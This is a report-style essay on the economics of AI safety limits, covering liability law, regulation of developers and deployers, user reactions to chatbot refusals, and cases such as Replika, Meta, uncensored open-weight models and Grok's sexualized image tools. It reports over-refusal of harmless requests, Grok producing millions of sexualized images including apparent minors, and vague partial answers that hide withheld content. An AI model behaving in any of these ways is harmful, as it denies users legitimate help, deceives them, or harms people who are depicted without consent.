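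The award depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right addition would be $100 million. Weil wants technical researchers to help develop the basis for such estimates, but a court would still have to choose between experts whose figures may differ tenfold or more. A developer worth $300 million also could not pay the $1 billion. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk, Weil's framework therefore adds strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

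Firms might also prevent the near misses that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would then be large only where measures against the small harm also reduce the large one. This would improve the incentive, but courts would have to estimate another quantity.

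In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledged two limits of punitive damages. Some catastrophes may come without a near miss, so courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk. A lab that pushes ahead may also lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, and Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to hold the first lab liable for what follows. Punitive damages therefore make a developer pay for the risk of its own model but not for its part in starting a race.

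American courts could not apply the scheme under current law, which generally requires proof of negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead give liability the main role. Shavell's analysis gives the first three some support, because firms could not pay for a catastrophe and, without a near miss, there would be no lawsuit until it was too late. Weil's strongest argument is that regulators also know little about which models are dangerous, so a rule may require the wrong precautions.

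### Rules for deployers and rules for developers

A law can apply to a product's developer, its deployer, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and a deployer that then adds to both. The two firms share the revenue. The law sets a minimum level of safety, and a weak minimum that applies only to the deployer can make the product less safe.

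In their main example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each firm maximizes its profit by adding 0.25 units, which earn it 0.125 in revenue and cost it 0.0625. Total safety is therefore 0.5. The developer receives half the revenue from that total, or 0.25, so its profit from safety is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

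Suppose the law now requires the deployer to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, which is below the current level of 0.5. The developer can then invest nothing in safety and leave the deployer to reach 0.4 alone. The deployer complies because it still makes a small profit on safety (0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04). The developer collects 0.2 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it made without the rule, so it stops investing and total safety falls to 0.4.

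In this example, the developer gains by free-riding once the minimum exceeds 0.375, and the rule can no longer reduce safety once the minimum reaches 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will reduce safety whenever the model's costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Rules that cover only the developer never reduce safety in the model.

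Rules for both firms can raise both firms' profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the total to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 from safety, compared with 0.1875 before. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the deployer would go back to adding 0.25 once the developer had added its 0.5.

Tsoy (2026) studies a similar supply chain in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and finds no backfiring. The table shows where the assumptions differ.

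| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | One in the main analysis | Two or more, competing for customers |
| Deployer's response, without a rule, if the developer invests less | Adds the same amount as before, so total safety falls | Makes up the difference, so total safety holds |
| Developer's income | A share of revenue | A fee negotiated after it has invested in safety |
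| Effect of a weak rule for deployers only | Can reduce total safety | None |

The deployer's response explains most of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further bit of safety costs a deployer more than the last, however much the developer has already done. The deployer stops after adding 0.25 unless the law requires more, and that requirement gives the developer a chance to free-ride. In Tsoy's model, the cost of safety data is constant and its benefit shrinks as total safety rises, so each deployer aims for a particular total. If that total is 10, the deployer adds 6 when the developer supplies 4, and 7 when the developer supplies 3. A legal minimum of 8 then changes nothing. A minimum of 12 forces deployers to do more, but the developer never responds by investing less than before. The developer can charge deployers for work that saves them money, so cutting its own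 effort would lower its fee.

Which model is closer to reality depends on whether deployers can replace safety work that a developer leaves out. A bank can write its own filter against bad financial advice, but it probably cannot test a general model for dangerous biological knowledge as well as the developer could. The risk of backfiring therefore seems greatest for safety work that only developers do well, and a regulator can avoid it by covering developers as well as deployers.

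In Tsoy's model, competition among deployers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the industry. With m deployers and a degree of substitution γ between their products, from 0 to 1, a given reduction in accident costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry. For five deployers and γ = 0.5, that is about 2.3 times. But competition also cuts profits, and adding deployers reduces what each would invest on its own.

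This result seems to contradict the two-firm game, where competition led both firms to drop their mechanisms, but the two models differ in who pays for accidents. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money, through a damaged reputation or penalties, and that more safety training does not make an AI model less useful. The analysis therefore excludes customers lost because of refusals. Competition can favour safety when harm costs the seller money, as with a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. Tsoy's analysis gives no reason to expect the same of an image tool whose victims are strangers and whose users want fewer limits.

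The developer may invest too little in safety because its work makes every deployer's product safer, but it captures only part of that value in fees. Deployers would pay more as a group, but each negotiates separately. Making the developer liable does not necessarily help. If the law moves existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees by the same amount, and safety and profits do not change. Adding new liability increases safety if firms can prevent most of the accidents, but can reduce it if they cannot, because lower profits leave less to gain from investing. The finding that transferring liability has no effect assumes that every firm can pay. Shavell's reasoning implies that moving a judgment-proof deployer's liability to a wealthier developer should strengthen the incentive to invest in safety.

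Tsoy compares three ways for a government to increase safety investment.

- Audits that hold the developer to a minimum never reduce total safety. A moderate minimum also raises the industry's total profit as long as deployers are still investing themselves, but one that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market.
- Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI.
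- Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. They should go to deployers if deployers are still investing in safety, and otherwise to the developer. A subsidy to the developer could also make up for the fees that deployers fail to offer, with a tax on the firms covering part of the cost.

The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, in which audits catch every violation (p = 1 in Becker's terms) and fines are large enough to secure compliance. A regulator with a one-in-four chance of catching a violation would need a penalty four times as large to get the same result, and might prefer subsidies if it could not impose a penalty that large.

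Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and that happen often enough for a deployer to measure their cost. A deployer has no comparable record of biological weapon attacks from which to estimate their cost, and the harm from one could exceed the deployer's total assets. Competition among deployers therefore cannot be relied on to make them pay for protection against such attacks.

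## Experiments and surveys: what users want from a restricted model

In the two-firm game, a firm's incentive to drop safety mechanisms depends on how many customers would leave for a model with fewer limits. No experiment has measured that number directly, but several have measured how people react when a model refuses a request.

### How much a refusal annoys people

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Participants asked harmless-looking questions while playing an assigned role. For instance, one person requested classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and another requested them in order to offend particular groups. The chatbot gave one of five prepared replies:

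- a full answer
- a direct refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers related help
- partial compliance, a deliberately vague answer that never admits to holding anything back.

Full answers scored about 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. The table shows how many points lower the other replies scored.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Ethical appropriateness |
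|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.62 |

A direct refusal cut satisfaction to about 2.1. Partial compliance prevented about three-fifths of that drop, while giving a reason for refusing prevented less than a quarter.

The form of the reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, compared with 0.04% for the user's motive. Participants preferred a full answer even when their role was malicious.

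Zheng and colleagues also report that people in malicious roles reacted worse to refusals than people in harmless roles, but their published coefficients, added together, show the opposite. Every refusal of a harmless role in their study was a mistake by the chatbot, and their statistical model has a separate term for the effect of such mistakes. With that term included, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for harmless roles and 3.0 for malicious ones.

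The questions all sounded innocent. One was "How do vaccines work?", which almost anyone would find it absurd for a chatbot to refuse. The study therefore mainly measures reactions to over-refusal, and a refusal to explain bomb-making might annoy people less. The participants were also playing a role, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused to answer.

### Refusals compared with wrong answers

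People can find a refusal more annoying than a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers and hallucinations (plausible but false answers). One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four refusals, with or without an explanation.

In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. They noticed that the hallucinations were less accurate than the true answers. When there were two refusals, adding a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

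Despite this, the groups did not differ in their overall rating of the system, which covered trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. A few refusals may irritate people without putting them off the product. However, participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others.

Participants also judged the answers of the system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that answered everything. This is discouraging for a developer that hopes customers will see restraint as a sign of quality. However, the system refused by saying it did not know the answer, so people might interpret a safety refusal differently.

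### Refusals in head-to-head votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests. It separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as a model's statement that it has no access to live data.

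Ethical refusals won 8% of their contests, compared with 16% for technical refusals and 36% for ordinary answers (many contests end in a tie). Ethical refusals won 4% of their contests against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. After adjusting for the competing models and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

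Voters were slightly more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was plainly harmful, but still seldom preferred them. These refusals won 11% of contests when an automated moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. They won 15% when the prompt was about illegal activity, but only 5% when it was sexual or violent.

These votes probably make the commercial damage look larger than it is. Arena visitors see a refusal beside another model's answer, and many come to test chatbots. An office worker whose employer provides a single chatbot doesn't see a second answer for comparison.

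*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain share. Such a rule would remove unrestricted rivals' main selling point, but it could also make the market less competitive. However, the estimates come from votes cast for free rather than from purchases.

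### Whether annoyed users leave

Chat logs offer some evidence of what people do after a refusal. Models answer partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message in each case. The data were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

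Directly comparing refused and answered conversations would have overstated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. Some users keep trying after a refusal. In one group, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, which makes the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request.

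These figures do not measure lost customers, because a person who ends a conversation may return the next day. The logs also come from research websites that attract enthusiasts, and many of the models are old. None of these studies had people choose between a restricted and an unrestricted model at a given price, so they do not show how many would switch or what they would pay. Download and usage records come closer to showing this.

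### Why the same people may want limits on everyone

Opinion polls seem to show the opposite. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

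A person could sensibly subscribe to an unrestricted chatbot and also vote to ban it, because a ban would restrict everyone else too. Suppose 1,000 people can each use an unrestricted model, which is worth $20 a year to its user. Each user also does 5 cents of harm a year to every other person, through scams or fake images, for example. If everyone uses the model, each person gains $20 and suffers about $50 of harm, so all 1,000 would be better off under a rule that restricted everyone. Without such a rule, anyone who gives up the model loses $20 and still suffers the harm that the others do.

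People also know their own intentions, which a filter has to infer. A novelist may resent a refusal to describe a poisoning and still want the model to refuse to help poisoners. The Quinnipiac poll fits this explanation, since respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

The polls also have weaknesses, since respondents can support a safety standard without giving anything up, and someone who wants slower development in general may still object to a particular filter. The polls and the experiments also had different participants, so the contrast between them does not prove that the same people hold both views. A developer can lose sales right away if users dislike refusals, whereas public support for safety rules affects the firm mainly if politicians act on it.

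Neither kind of evidence shows much about what the victims of other people's use would want. The experiments and votes record the opinion of the person making the request. If someone asks for a fake nude of a classmate, the requester rates the response. The classmate might consider a refusal the best possible answer, but isn't asked. National polls do include potential victims, but a general question about safety standards cannot show which filters they would want or how many refusals of harmless requests they would accept in exchange for protection.

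### What better refusals could recover

Developers may be able to regain some user satisfaction without giving up protection, most safely by refusing fewer harmless requests. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, often jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful prompts, but many of these refusals probably protected nobody. Refusing less often might also make explanations more effective, as it did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

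Better wording could also help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and found that most of them justified their refusals on ethical grounds, in language that implies the user did something wrong. The study did not ask users for ratings, so it shows only that developers have room to change the tone. Pasch found that ethical refusals won more votes when they were longer or engaged more closely with the request. It is uncertain whether voters rewarded the explanation or just the length, because longer answers in general also won more votes, although longer technical refusals did not clearly do so.

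Partial compliance recovered the most satisfaction in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but users do not learn that the model is withholding anything. Participants rated these vague answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. A user who believed a vague answer about a drug interaction was complete could come to harm by acting on it. The study did not test whether a determined user could piece together dangerous instructions from several partial answers. A more open version would tell the user what the model was leaving out and then give the safe part, though users might find this less satisfying.

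A single better-worded reply may also matter less in a long conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, found that users' experience of a refusal begins before they open the chat and changes as the conversation continues, which experiments with single questions don't capture.

Even modestly better refusals could change a developer's decision. In the earlier image filter example, removing the filter left the developer $5 million better off. If better refusals recovered more than $5 million of the lost earnings with the filter still on, removing it would no longer be profitable. It is unknown whether higher satisfaction scores would bring in that much money.

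This works best for customers whose requests were harmless or who can use a safe alternative. A student with a chemistry question may be content with a general explanation. A politer refusal is unlikely to keep a customer who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because that is what the filter exists to prevent.

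## Usage records: what happens when limits are loosened or tightened

A developer that changes what its chatbot will do can see from its own records how many customers complain, cancel or sign up. Outsiders have to rely on press reports, public download counts and estimates from firms that track app use. These sources are incomplete, but they cover people using real products, whereas in many of the experiments people played a role or rated prepared replies.

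### Replika removes erotic chat and restores part of it

Replika is a companion app, available since 2016, whose users can make the chatbot their friend, mentor, partner or spouse. Its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in early February 2023. Business Insider (2023) noted that the removal came shortly after Vice reported complaints that some chatbots had become "unbearably sexually aggressive". Italy's data protection authority had also ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data or face a fine of up to €20 million, because the app put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk and did not verify ages.

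Many users were distressed. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who had "married" a chatbot in the app and then found that it rebuffed him. Some paying customers reported getting refunds. In late March, about seven weeks after the removal, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, partly reversed it. According to Motherboard, anyone who had an account before 1 February 2023 could return to the old version. New customers still got no erotic content.

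This compromise makes commercial sense because existing customers could cancel or demand their money back, while future customers would know what they were buying. Kuyda said that only a small portion of people used the app for sex, which suggests that a minority can reverse a decision if it is upset enough. Users disputed this picture of the product and had collected Replika adverts that promised sexual content, The Decoder reported. Existing customers got the unfiltered version back even though Kuyda had said that the company could not yet make the app both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone".

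### Meta rewrites its rules for chatbots

Meta changed course faster, with little influence from its customers. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's rules for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, a document of more than 200 pages that permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

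Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent it questions that same month, before the story appeared. It later called the passages an error. The Office of Senator Markey argued in a letter to Meta that minors should have no access to its chatbots. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta then tightened its limits further by blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

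Parents could hardly object to rules they had never seen. In Becker's terms, the chance of a penalty was close to zero until a journalist had the document, and then it jumped. Deleting the passages cost Meta almost nothing, so the case shows that publicity can work quickly when a limit costs the developer little. It is weaker evidence of how publicity would affect a limit that protects strangers and costs a developer a lot of revenue.

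### OpenAI announces an adult mode and shelves it

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. One adviser warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). Another worry was that errors in age checks could expose large numbers of minors to explicit content.

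OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to return to the idea, Android Authority reported in *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits applied. In August 2026, OpenAI had launched a version for users aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on self-harm, violence and sexual content, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026).

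Competition from Anthropic and Google pushed OpenAI to concentrate on its main products rather than loosen its limits. The simple two-firm game would predict that OpenAI would loosen them to match xAI, whose Grok already had a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails, as TechSpot pointed out. But loosening a limit can be expensive when it requires a reliable age check and a team to run it, and those staff could otherwise work on something that more customers want.

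### How many people download unrestricted models

People who want fewer limits than OpenAI sets can download an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse less, usually from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for ordinary ones. Later counts appear in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) and the security company ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026).

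| | Period | Altered models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies | Not given |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | 6,644 after merging duplicates | 22 million in 30 days |

In 2025 this was still a niche. All the altered models together had about as many downloads as the 38.4 million of one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ThreatDown later found half of Sokhansanj's total in a single month, even though it searched for fewer terms, so demand has probably grown a great deal. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable, and ThreatDown, which sells protection against cyberattacks, relied on publishers' own labels for their models.

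Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine may download it again each time, while one downloaded copy can serve thousands of users through an app. The number of models is an even worse measure of demand. 10a Labs found that new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after altering a model became much easier in late 2025, which is a change in supply.

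It is also hard to tell what people do with these models, because the models run on users' own computers and developers can't monitor their use. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) found only anecdotes, ranging from pornography to an Islamic State supporter's claim to have researched explosives. Apps built on the models give some indication of how they are used. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 such apps as explicitly malicious, and the other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

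Image tools are easier to observe when they run on a shared website. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to free tools on Hugging Face, including some it had set up itself. It found that 73% of requests were sexual and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. For this kind of product, the demand for fewer limits is largely a demand to sexualize other people.

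### Role-play and the drift to open-weight models

OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models and logs which model handles each request, so its records, unlike download counts, show actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured this traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of the traffic on open-weight models, and programming another 15% to 20%. On Chinese open-weight models, role-play made up about 33%.

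Closed models, which customers can reach only through a provider's service, fell from about 70% of role-play traffic in May 2025 to 42% late in the year, while open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role-players partly because content filters constrain those models less.

That explanation is plausible, but the 52% does not measure demand for erotica or for altered models. The role-play category combines adult content with games and ordinary storytelling. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored, so nearly all this traffic went to models with whatever refusals their developers had trained into them. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, which matters to someone who chats for hours. And closed models may not have lost role-players in absolute terms,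 since their share fell while the market grew.

### What a free substitute does to the incentive

Free unrestricted models reduce the harm that any one developer's guardrails can prevent, because users who are refused can get the same thing elsewhere. A rival outside the regulator's reach has the same effect. A developer can use this to argue against a costly rule, so a regulator would want to act on the free models too. Removing an original model from Hugging Face achieves little, because other people have repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. But three accounts made 52% of those copies, so acting against the largest redistributors would reach more of the supply.

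The free models also make dropping the filter less profitable. Users who most want no limits are the most likely to have left already for a free product that sends no data to its developer. In the earlier image filter example, the developer hoped for $20 million in extra sales and a $5 million saving, against $20 million in expected losses. If more than a quarter of those extra sales had gone to free models, removing the filter would lose money and the developer would keep it.

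The size of either effect depends on how good the substitute is. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WYSU, but running one takes a suitable computer and some effort. A teenager who impulsively tries to make a fake nude of a classmate might give up if the app on their phone refused. Some people also pay for convenience. 10a Labs describes a commercial service, Venice.ai, that charges for access to uncensored models closely related to the free ones. A mainstream developer could still win some of these customers by loosening its limits, though fewer than the download figures might suggest.

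### Claude's rise after the Pentagon dispute

Customers sometimes move towards a developer that refuses to loosen its limits. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to relax restrictions on military use of Claude, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place in US app downloads the next day. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%.

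Claude held first place in the download chart for little more than a week, and ChatGPT was back on top by 9 March. The chart ranks apps only by new installations, and Claude kept gaining users after it slipped to second. The table gives estimates from Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), of each app's share of daily US chatbot app users.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
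| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

By its June brief, Apptopia put Claude at roughly 17%. Revenue from Claude's phone apps also grew, from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, according to estimates carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%*. ChatGPT's apps still took in more, at $312.2 million. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that six-month retention of new users on Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%.

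So the gain lasted, but the dispute may explain only part of it. Claude was already climbing before then. It ranked about 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February, according to the television station KQ2, and entered the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Updates to Claude had also attracted attention that month. Users who came in March because of the news would probably not have stayed until the autumn if the product had been poor.

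ChatGPT's losses are even harder to attribute to the dispute. Its share fell by 3.3 percentage points from February to March, the same amount as from January to February. Apptopia found that most of the share ChatGPT lost before that had gone to Google's Gemini. Many of Claude's new users also seem to have kept ChatGPT. The proportion of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May, and well over half of Claude's users also had ChatGPT.

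The restrictions that Anthropic defended covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so people who installed Claude in support gave up nothing they wanted to do themselves. Their choice fits the polls, in which Americans favour limits on AI in general, and does not contradict the experiments, in which people dislike being refused. It also rewarded a widely reported stand. The week before, Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* noted, but installs still surged.

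### Changes that arrive together

Publicity, prices and new features tend to change at the same time as limits, and usage records show only the combined effect. Claude had an advertisement, product updates and a dispute with the government within one month. Open-weight models improved while role-players were moving to them. Grok's downloads are difficult to interpret for the same reason. ChatGPT's adult mode never launched, so it has no usage records.

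A developer could separate these influences by loosening a limit for a random selection of customers and comparing them with the rest. That would be reckless for some limits, but firms sometimes create a similar comparison by accident. People who joined Replika in the last days of January 2023 could get erotic chat back, while people who joined a few days later could not. Both groups otherwise had the same app and read the same news about it. If Luka compared the share of each group still paying a year later, it would have a fair estimate of how many customers it lost because of the limit. The estimate would be too low if the people who most wanted erotic chat had heard about the removal and never signed up.

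## Case study: Grok's image tools, 2025 to 2026

During 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI loosened the limits on its chatbot, Grok, while trying to catch up with ChatGPT. This is the best-documented case of a developer relaxing its limits to gain users, because former employees, researchers and regulators have described what xAI changed and what followed. People can use Grok through its app and website, or on the social network X (formerly Twitter), where it replies publicly to posts that tag its account. Musk controlled both xAI and X throughout, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought them in February 2026.

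### Longer conversations and looser rules

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that in meeting after meeting, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. A team judged by that number has a reason to dislike refusals, which sometimes cut conversations short in the chat logs Kireyev studied.

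xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that policy. One person who worked on the image generator was now free to label AI-made nudes, and often saw requests to "undress" someone. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. xAI also launched Ani, an animated companion with instructions to be jealous, possessive and sexual so that users would keep chatting.

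For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compares the team's size with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, which is one team member for every 28 to 42 million users. However, the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and other people shared responsibility for the image tools. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

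Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X typically caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which would not include a photo that Grok had just edited. Staff who wanted to raise concerns had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. The problem was also public by June 2025, when one post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

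Unusually, this account covers safety work that a developer never did as well as limits it removed. It relies on former employees, some of them anonymous, who may judge the company harshly. Documents support parts of the account. In one of them, a waiver, xAI asked staff to agree to work with sexual content. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

### Three million images in eleven days

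In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter a photo. Many users replied to women's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

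The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* attributes another estimate from the same weeks to the New York Times and the same nonprofit. They put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more in nine days, which is at least 200,000 a day, compared with about 270,000 a day in the broader estimate. AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women.

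These figures don't show how many of the images were illegal. A fake picture of an adult in a bikini may be legal in one country and illegal in another, and it is often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict the estimate of 23,000, because an image can sexualize a child who is partly dressed. Musk also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes get an unexpected result, and that xAI would fix such bugs immediately. But "put her in a bikini" is a plain request, and Grok produced images in response to many requests like it.

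### Whether the looser limits won users

Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than on the same days in December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by Siddiqui and colleagues. The app, which had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps, entered the top ten. Musk celebrated the rise on X and attributed it to Grok's up-to-the-second information. He also posted repeatedly about its new model.

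Publicity may have contributed more to the surge than the looser limits did. xAI had relaxed its rules and released its sexual companions months earlier, but the surge came when the scandal put Grok in the news. People who wanted to alter a photo could do so on X without downloading the Grok app. xAI had also announced new restrictions before the last five days of the period. Claude's downloads also jumped after the Pentagon dispute, so heavy news coverage may attract users whether or not a developer loosens its limits.

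Downloads are also a poor guide to profit, since many people who try an app out of curiosity never pay for it. Even so, xAI's managers could see no sign in the figures that customers were punishing the company. Any penalty for offering the tools would have to come from governments, courts or business partners.

### From blaming users to restricting them

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

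Officials responded within days. On 2 January two French members of parliament complained to Paris prosecutors, who added the images to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users.

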